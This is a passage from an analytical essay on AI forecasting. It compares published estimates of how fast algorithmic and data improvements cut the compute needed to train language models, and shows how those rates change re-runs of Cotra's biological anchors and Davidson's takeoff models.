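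Another reader disputed Byrnes's claim that the eight-month estimate is mostly an artefact of the method. Epoch AI's data include many models of different sizes from the years after 2018, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the method should have found no progress in those years. This is right in principle, but time and compute rise together in the data, so the method separates their effects poorly. Ho now accepts in his Epoch AI essay that statistical estimates like his tend to assume that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, and that much of the measured gain could come from scaling up a handful of inventions.

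#### The nanochat check

Byrnes tested his account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The cost of matching GPT-2 on these tasks therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which at first seems to strongly support fast algorithmic progress.

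Byrnes proposed this division:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600.

On these numbers, learning algorithms improved by 26 percent a year, with a halving time of three years. Algorithms and data together improved 40×, with a halving time of 16 months. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, and Byrnes chose the others so that the product would match the required total. The exercise therefore shows that cost could halve every nine months with slow progress in algorithms, but it is not evidence that this progress was slow. Later experiments on the same period give a better test of his guess about data.

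### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which performs far better than Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, even though he calls their designs and training set-ups practically identical. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008.

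Spending on data also suggests that better data improves models. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply labelled data, at around $1 billion each, most of it probably from AI developers. Developers would be unlikely to pay experts to write questions and worked answers on this scale if the results did not improve their models.

He admits that he presents no detailed evidence, and his main example doesn't isolate data quality. Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, so some of the model's advantage comes from more compute. The comparison also uses benchmark scores, whereas the 22,000× figure is based on predicting text, and one reader of the LessWrong version doubted that better data had much effect on it. A co-author of the Gundlach study said that its results do not show that data accounts for the gap the study left unexplained.

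The objection is strong for synthetic exam questions, which should do little to help a model predict Wikipedia text, but weaker for data in general, since adding Wikipedia to a training set clearly helps. Ho gives weight to both data and scale. He notes in the Epoch AI essay that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which can be explained by better data but not by scale dependence. But some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and models that learned from larger ones still find very fast progress.

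#### Training old designs on new data

As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 and its web text to OLMo-2 and a heavily filtered collection called UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

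At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. These are efficiency gains of 51 and 24 percent a year. Byrnes had guessed 8× for data and 5× for algorithms over nearly the same period, so the experiment supports his rough estimate that data contributed more than algorithms.

Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a joint gain of 57 percent a year, or about 15× in total, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×. Patel and Han call the contributions mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. The joint figure matters more for a forecast, and it corresponds to a halving time of 18 months.

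The result may not hold for frontier models. Careful filtering helps a small model a great deal because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model can also learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank with scale until, with enough compute, it was best not to filter at all. The model recipes also include changes meant mainly to keep very large runs stable, which do almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP. Both effects would increase algorithms' share of the gains in larger runs. However, the experiment leaves out synthetic data, text written by experts and everything after pre-training, so it probably understates the total contribution of data.

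### What Cotra's rate was supposed to measure

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra started from the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 architectures and algorithms. For the neural network anchors, to which she gives most of the weight, she imagined scaling up "the architectures of the largest current neural networks" and gave Transformers as her example. Her baseline therefore includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, along with any benefit it brings at larger scales. Adding the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs to her model as progress after 2020 would count that advantage twice.

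The revised 3,360× gain divided by the Transformer's 352× leaves only 9.5×. If all of that remaining gain came in the six years after 2017, efficiency apart from the Transformer grew by 46 percent a year. Without the Chinchilla correction, the remaining gain is 2.6×, or 17 percent a year. Cotra's halving times of 24 to 42 months correspond to growth of between 22 and 41 percent a year.

| What counts as progress | Source | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) |
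|---|---|---|---|
| Refinements of the Transformer, 2017–2023 | Calculated from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.17 | 53 |
| The same with the Chinchilla correction | Calculated from the same paper | 1.46 | 22 |
| Model recipes, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | 1.24 | 39 |
| Core learning algorithms since 2018, without Chinchilla | Byrnes | 1.3 | 32 |
| Model recipes and data together, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | 1.57 | 18 |
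| All gains over LSTMs, 2012–2023 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 11 |
| All training, including post-training | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 3.6 |

If progress means better architectures and learning algorithms, Cotra's rates were about right. The main doubt is how to count Chinchilla, which lowers compute by training a smaller model on more text. Cotra fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain. Her worked example uses about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples for 3 × 10^14 parameters, or roughly two per parameter, while Chinchilla's rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. Examples and tokens are not quite the same, but applying the new rule without shrinking the model would have raised her compute requirement.

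Cotra's own words give the narrow definition some support. In the section that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she describes ordinary progress as coming from "iteratively improving architectures and learning algorithms". But she wanted to measure the fall in the computation "required to solve a fixed task", and better data reduces that computation just as a better optimiser does. Her model's other terms are the initial requirement, the price of compute and spending, so a saving from data or post-training can only be counted as algorithmic progress. Her forecast therefore needs the broad definition, whichever one she had in mind when she chose the rate.

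On that definition Cotra's rates were too slow, but it is less certain by how much. The joint gain that Patel and Han measured, 57 percent a year, compounds to almost 2 OOM over ten years, compared with 1.5 OOM at Cotra's fastest rate and 0.9 at her slowest. That is a moderate error, and the case for a much larger one depends on post-training and on estimates from published models. Ho's best guess for all training is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×, and he is unsure whether progress was that fast before post-training grew in importance. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released six years earlier, and Ho finds that hard to believe.

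Some of the broader gains may also belong in the 2020 baseline. Cotra asked what researchers could do in two to five years, which is enough time to clean up web text. She also described training a customer-service model on human ratings, and improving a programming model by rewarding code that runs without errors and passes its tests. Developers have since made both ideas central to post-training. A forecaster who counts the whole benefit of these methods as progress since 2020 would be including work Cotra had already assumed people could do, although she did not estimate how much compute it would save.

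Even the narrow rates could be too slow if some algorithmic gains grow with compute. The measurements compare training runs of at most 10^23 FLOP, while the median requirement on Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34. Suppose an invention made after 2020 gives a twofold gain at 10^24 FLOP, and this gain grows by 20 percent with each further tenfold increase in compute. At 10^34 FLOP, the gain would be 12×. Mixture-of-experts models may behave this way, but nobody can check this at anything near the relevant scale.

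The caps in Cotra's model limit how much a faster rate of algorithmic progress can lower the compute requirements. At 57 percent a year, the medium-horizon requirement would reach its cap of 3 OOM in about 15 years instead of 20. At 10× a year since 2020, every anchor would have reached its cap by 2025, including the evolution anchor with its cap of 5 OOM. Anyone who uses the 10× rate in the model also has to decide whether the caps were wrong.

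## Estimates from models released since 2023

The eight-month estimate stops at models from 2023 and covers only pre-training. Estimates from newer models mostly imply faster progress, with central values from about 3× to 60× a year. They vary partly because researchers measured different things and partly because training compute is known for few models.

### From text prediction to combined benchmarks

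Loss on a fixed text was a comparable measure across a decade of models, but it does not reflect much of what has changed since 2023. Post-training can make a model better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting Wikipedia text. Loss is also a poor way to compare models trained on different data, which is why Patel and Han scored their retrained models on benchmarks instead.

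A single benchmark covers too short a period. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark saturates in one to three years, after which the best models all score too close to the top to be told apart. A very hard benchmark cannot distinguish weak models, because they all score zero. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one index. In late 2025, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averaged ten benchmarks.

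### The cheapest model to reach each score

The most direct method is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models on a plot of log compute against date gives the rate. If the lowest training compute needed to reach the score was 10^25 FLOP in one January and 10^24 the next, the requirement fell by one OOM in a year.

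*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. In it, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index. The median of twelve lines was 16× a year, a halving time of three months. Their judgement-weighted average was 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. Either figure gives a halving time of about two months.

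The line for a score of 45, where the requirement appears to fall 30,000× a year, has a large effect on the average. It begins with Grok 3, which had an unusually large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later, probably with much less compute, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Without this line, and with the other weights unchanged, the average falls from 57× to about 25×. The median, however, stayed at 16× when Scher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B.

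The method also selects for errors. If Epoch AI has underestimated a model's compute, that model is likely to appear to have used the least compute for its score, whereas a model with overestimated compute is usually excluded from the line. Mistaken entries, which Scher later corrected, had pushed an early version of the result to 200× a year. Scher's overall guess, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

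### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can compare two models that share none. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year.

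To get a rate of algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them partly avoids earlier studies' problem of confusing the effects of compute and algorithms. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

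The result is very sensitive to k, because k divides the exponent.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

If compute helps less, better algorithms and data must explain more of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The choice between 4× and 20× therefore depends on a dozen models from one company.

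Their other methods gave estimates too far apart to settle the question. A regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20× a year (interval 7× to 40×). Estimating k from all models together, with no allowance for date, gave only 2.7× to 3.5×, but this method attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, since larger models also tend to be newer. A direct comparison like Scher's gave a median of 10× and a range from 2× to 400×. Such comparisons can be badly wrong when the models were released close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

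### A rate from the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon instead of an index. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Their equation is

growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon ÷ ε) − growth of physical compute,

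where ε is the percentage by which one percent more compute lengthens the horizon. All growth rates are logarithmic.

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ε, the elasticity of time horizon with respect to compute, was about 0.45. Dividing the growth rate by ε gives a rate of about 2.6 a year for effective compute, or 14× a year. After removing the growth in physical compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9× to 37×. The estimate includes post-training and is based on something closer to useful work than text prediction. But ε comes from only two families, and the benefit of compute seemed to level off in the largest models. A smaller ε would raise the estimate.

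Much of the gap between this result and the faster estimates may come from the period covered. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. Using that rate in the equation above, with everything else unchanged, raises the result from 3.5× to more than 20×.

Leading models seem to have improved faster recently. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. If growth in physical compute did not also speed up, then under these equations the whole acceleration comes from algorithms and data. The average rate since 2019 would then be too low for recent years, but a rate fitted to 2024 and 2025 may reflect a temporary burst.

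### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b provides a check that needs much less statistics. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, in August 2025, a little over five years after GPT-3. Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that the two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

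Ho used the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate roughly how much compute a model of the older type would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between about 37× and 4,300× over 5.2 years. If GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, scaling up older methods to match gpt-oss-20b's score would have taken between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

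Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve makes compute look too useful and the saving too small. But the comparison also overstates the saving, because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and could have learned from the outputs of larger models. Even the low estimate, 2× a year, is a halving time of 12 months, twice as fast as Cotra's fastest assumption.

A second pair of models gives a similar result. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and scores higher on MMLU. The training compute needed to match GPT-4's MMLU score therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

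### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher's figure describes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that another model already has. Developers who are catching up know the goal is achievable, may know how the leader achieved it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain available to a developer that is training the most capable model yet and has none of these advantages.

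A timeline model such as Cotra's has to use the frontier rate, because no transformative model exists yet to copy. Suppose TAI requires a hundred times more compute than the largest affordable run, and only better algorithms can close the gap. Closing it would take about a year and a half at 20× a year, but more than three years at 4×. A forecaster who used a catch-up rate of 20× when frontier progress was 4× would get a date almost two years too early, and the error would grow with the size of the gap.

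The catch-up rate affects how soon other developers can follow. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3× to 60× a year. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, a rule that covers only large training runs will eventually fail to cover it. This is true whether the saving comes from a new algorithm or from copying.

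Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on what old methods would have achieved with more compute. The main estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues and the estimate from time horizons are attempts to infer this from the slopes of model families. Both follow leading models, so they are closer in kind to what Cotra's model needs than Scher's 16× to 60× is. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, their estimate rose from 6× to 9×. An increase was expected, but the range for the 9× estimate is 3× to 40×.

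### Distillation, tuning and uncounted compute

#### Learning from a larger model

A distilled model can look extremely efficient because the usual figures leave out the compute of the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute, an apparent 33-fold gain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them changed the estimate only from 6× to 5×, which suggests that distillation does not explain the fast rate. The test is weak, though, because companies often don't disclose distillation, and some models in the main analysis may have used it. The researchers suspect that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it appeared, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Scher replies that existing models will always help to train later ones, so a measure of catch-up should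 include distillation. That is reasonable for measuring catch-up, but it is also a reason not to use the result to forecast progress at the frontier.

#### Tuning to the tests

Developers may also train models to score well on popular benchmarks without improving them as much at other work. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported with ten that they had not. Models' measured capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

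At their average k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If tuning had caused all 0.12 units over two years, removing its effect would lower a rate of 6× a year to about 4×. The test could miss tuning that raises scores on both reported and unreported benchmarks, since the two may be similar.

Other evidence suggests recent gains are uneven. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures after reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on such conditions. Ho thinks tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models do generalise to some extent.

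#### Extra compute when the model runs

Some of the advantage of reasoning models comes from compute used to produce each answer (inference compute) rather than from training. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, which makes recent models look more efficient to train. Tadepalli cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold is worth roughly a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. If that holds for reasoning, using ten times as much compute on each answer could account for a large part of a year's measured progress.

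Scher's example suggests that newer models don't always use more inference compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with an eleventh of the training compute. It wrote about seven times as much text on the Intelligence Index, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with 72 billion, so its total inference compute was probably lower. The two base models had very similar scores, so the newer model's higher score came from post-training, including reasoning. The newer base model still needed much less training compute to match the older one.

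Falling prices are also evidence against the idea that developers have merely moved the cost from training to use. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13× a year since 2023. This figure also reflects cheaper hardware and changes in companies' margins, so it doesn't measure training efficiency. It does show that answers of a given quality have become much cheaper, even when newer models generate more text.

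#### Unpublished post-training compute

Most estimates pair a model's score after post-training with its compute from pre-training alone. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models. If so, leaving it out makes little difference for those models. Grok 4 is an exception, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes GPT-5 as the result of scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

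The size of the error depends on how quickly the omitted share of training compute grew. If post-training went from almost nothing to half of all training compute in two years, leaving it out would overstate the total gain by a factor of two and the yearly rate by a factor of about 1.4. That could turn a true rate of 4× per year into a measured rate of about 6×, but not 60×.

### Overall guesses and the share of post-training

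Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× a year corresponds to a halving time of six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with the eight-month estimate for language models and the 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from inference prices, and questions whether the three agree. Besides the doubt over engineering gains, it is unclear whether Amodei's number includes gains from better data or post-training.

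How companies measure progress would also affect such a figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure it every few months. Comparing each new method with its recent predecessor would leave out most of the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

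Ho's best guess of 10× a year covers all training, including post-training, for which he found little more than rough estimates. A set of estimates from 2023 put the gain from individual post-training methods mostly between 5× and 30×. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal figure of 3× a year, with no explanation. In 2025, Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models had brought roughly a 10× gain on science and mathematics benchmarks.

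A tenfold gain spread over two years is 3.2× a year. Multiplied by the 3× a year from pre-training, it gives 9.5× a year. This is close to Ho's guess, although he does not derive it this way. Progress at that rate would continue only if developers found another improvement as large as reasoning every two years. The published estimates that Ho draws on share many models and compute figures, so they are not independent checks on his guess.

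| Estimate | Data and method | Yearly gain | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025; slopes from two model families | 3.5× (95%: 1.9× to 37×) | 6.6 |
| Amodei, 2025 | Informal guess | About 4× | 6.0 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | 38 benchmarks; slopes from three model families | 6× (about 1× to 50× across families) | 4.6 |
| The same, direct comparison | Cheapest model in each band of capability | 10× (range 2× to 400×) | 3.6 |
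| The same, regression | Capability against compute and date | 20× (95%: 7× to 40×) | 2.8 |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | Cheapest model at each index score, 2023–2025 | 16× and 57× | 3.0 and 2.1 |
| The same, overall guess | Judgement | 20× (80%: 2× to 200×) | 2.8 |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement, all training | 10× (80%: 2× to 50×) | 3.6 |

For a model like Cotra's, the upper rows deserve more weight than Scher's figures. A central rate of 4× to 6× a year seems reasonable for 2023 to 2025, and 10× is well within the uncertainty. Even the lowest central estimate implies a much shorter halving time than any Cotra used. But the lower bounds of most of the intervals are near 2× a year, and the interval for one of the LLaMA families includes no progress.

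### Measurements from later in 2026

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates its Capabilities Index, which uses the same kind of curve as the 2025 study. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main reason. The revised index estimates capability, difficulty and slope together and reports a 90 percent interval for each model. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. The index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

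According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the revised index's statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so the calculation lowers it to 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On the index's curve, going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes as much extra capability as going from 91 to 99, so the choice of cut-off can matter for models that have nearly mastered a test.

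Better capability scores alone do not improve estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress, because the index contains no information about compute. Epoch AI notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. As of late November 2026, its published work on software progress includes no new rate for training efficiency based on the revised index.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best benchmark scores achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute and current post-training. If that limit rises from one year to the next at the same compute, the increase measures the combined progress in data, algorithms and post-training.

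Researchers have also started using text-prediction loss as a measure again. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from its codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. METR, where Cotra now works, published the analysis.

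These base models were measured before post-training, so neither reasoning nor tuning to benchmarks can easily explain the change. Larger training runs could explain it, and so could more or better code in the training data. Separating these causes from better algorithms requires knowing each model's training compute, which can't be determined from a loss curve alone. If a large part of the acceleration comes from algorithms or data, every rate in the table above is too slow for 2026.

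## Re-running the models with other inputs

In one re-run of Cotra's model, superforecasters supplied a shorter halving time than hers, yet the median date was 40 years later. Marius Hobbhahn and John Crox got much earlier dates from their re-runs, but both also lowered the estimate of the compute TAI requires, which seems to have mattered more than faster algorithmic progress.

### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

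The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, held a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Three of the questions corresponded roughly to inputs in Cotra's biological anchors model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into the model and kept Cotra's estimates of the required compute.

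| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

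With these inputs, the probability that someone could afford to train TAI by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to 20 percent, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar also ran the model with inputs from both ends of the superforecasters' ranges. The most aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2065, and the most conservative gave a median after 2100.

Spending made the most difference, followed by the price of compute. If the cost of the largest run starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $300 million by 2050. Cotra expected it to reach around $200 billion by about 2040.

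The shorter halving time did little to offset this. It came from superforecasters' predictions of training efficiency in image classification between 2024 and 2030, which Hadshar extended to 2100. Cotra had lengthened the halving times measured on narrow benchmarks, so Hadshar tried a similar adjustment. Multiplying the superforecasters' figure by 1.7, to 2.7 years, barely changed the model's output.

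The efficiency caps, which the re-run kept, explain why. On the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms can reduce the requirement by at most 3 OOM, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. That takes about 16 years with a halving time of 1.6 years and 27 years with one of 2.7. At the superforecasters' price, $35 million buys about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Their forecasts of price and spending imply that the compute a developer can afford grows by only 0.11 OOM a year, reaching 3 × 10^31 FLOP in about 2080. Algorithms reach the cap decades earlier at either halving time, so the date for this anchor's median is the same.

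By 2023, at least one training run had already cost more than the superforecasters' low spending forecast for the end of 2024. Many of them had started from costs at the time and applied a modest multiplier, and one team argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Their price forecast is hard to compare with Cotra's because it was for a chip's retail price, and she estimated that large companies pay two to three times less.

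The superforecasters themselves also thought early TAI much less likely than the model's 2090 median implies. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75 percent, whereas the model gives about 35 percent with their inputs. They evidently disagreed with other parts of the model too. Hadshar notes that the model's output is very sensitive to the compute requirement, which the tournament did not ask about. If TAI needs much less compute than Cotra thought, it could arrive early even if spending grows as slowly as the superforecasters predicted.

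### Hobbhahn's changes

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, shortened the halving time for the compute requirement to between 1.3 and 1.6 years. Together with several other changes, this moved the median from about 2052 to 2036. He used single values for the halving time and for hardware progress, although he objected to doing so. To account for the uncertainty this left out, he gave a separate personal forecast with a wider spread and a median of about 2041.

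He expected faster algorithmic progress for three main reasons. Transformers seemed to be improving faster than image classifiers. AI was starting to help with research, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices. And Cotra's estimate left out software that gets more work from each chip, such as compilers and the programming library PyTorch. Such software does not reduce the number of operations, so in Cotra's model it belongs with the price of compute.

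Hobbhahn's revised halving time probably explains less of the shift than his revised model size. Cotra's median assumption was that a transformative model would perform ten times as many operations per second as the brain, while Hobbhahn's was about a third as many. He argued that people learn from limited experience, under tight limits on energy, so a network with far more data and parallel hardware might not need to be as large. The argument is speculative, but the smaller size lowers the compute requirement about thirtyfold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and by more if the model also has fewer parameters to train.

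A two-year halving time lowers the requirement by 2.4 OOM between 2020 and 2036. A halving time of 1.45 years, the middle of Hobbhahn's range, lowers it by 3.3 OOM. The difference is 0.9 OOM, or only 0.6 OOM if the medium-horizon cap still applies.

Hobbhahn also changed the weights on the anchors, reducing the genome anchor from 10 to 1 percent and the evolution anchor from 10 to 3 percent, and raising the lifetime anchor from 5 to 10 percent. He made one change that delays TAI, lengthening the halving time for the price of compute from 2.5 to 2.8 years. In December 2023 he wrote that this had probably been a mistake, since chips improve faster when one counts the low-precision arithmetic that machine learning uses. By then his own median was 2030 or earlier, sooner than even the aggressive version of his re-run gave.

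### Davidson's inputs in 2023

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) built on Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement but modelled how research spending leads to better chips and algorithms. In this model, AI systems that can do part of the research also speed up later progress.

Like Cotra, Davidson made what the report calls a "conservative assumption" about algorithmic progress. Most measurements in specific areas showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but Davidson assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years for AI that could perform all cognitive tasks. Davidson estimated that assuming faster progress would bring that AI forward by two to five years.

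The model's median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors with the same distribution of compute requirements. Davidson attributes the difference to higher maximum spending, research done by AI, and the possibility of using very large amounts of compute to run the models. In Cotra's forecast, spending on the largest run grows by only 3 percent a year after reaching about $200 billion. Davidson expected it to keep doubling roughly every three years until it reached about one percent of world GDP. The two forecasts nearly agree on the halving time, so it explains little of the ten-year difference.

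Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public version of the model that lets visitors change the inputs and see new results. With its original best-guess inputs, this version gives a date of around 2040 for full automation of economic tasks. That date comes from a single run, whereas the 2043 median allows for uncertainty about the inputs.

### Crox's 2025 update

John Crox's re-run, which Alexander relies on in Astral Codex Ten, uses this interactive version. Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5× a year to about 12×, based on Epoch AI's estimates that physical compute was growing 4× to 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3×. He also lowered the compute needed for full automation, based on a judgement about how much work existing models could already do.

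| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and estimated that training them took around 10^27 effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent takes about 6 orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Crox used the 2.5 percent figure as the starting point and estimated that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP instead of the original 10^36.

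There is little evidence for that reduction of nearly 4 OOM. Crox cited tests by METR in which leading models matched human researchers who had about four hours for a machine learning task, but such tests do not measure what share of all research work a model could take over. Crox considered anything from 1 to 10 percent reasonable and acknowledged that a true value of 0.25 or 15 percent would change the forecast substantially.

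The new growth rates account for five or six years of the total 11-to-12-year shift if they are changed first, but only three or four if the compute requirement is lowered first, because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower. Crox's description of the growth rates as responsible for about half of the shift fits the first order better.

The new growth rates also combine two corrections, raising algorithmic progress from about 1.25× to 3× a year and roughly doubling the growth of physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over half of the increase. If Crox's shift in dates divides in the same proportion, faster algorithmic progress explains only two or three years of it, near the bottom of the range Davidson estimated in 2023.

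Crox modeled algorithmic progress of 3× a year by keeping Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research input brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and raising the input's growth to 140 percent a year. The input then grows 2.4-fold each year, which multiplies efficiency by 2.4^1.25, or about 3. The same rate of progress could also come from an input that grows slowly but brings larger gains with each doubling. In that case, research by AI would speed up progress much more, so the model's date depends on both how fast algorithms are improving and why.

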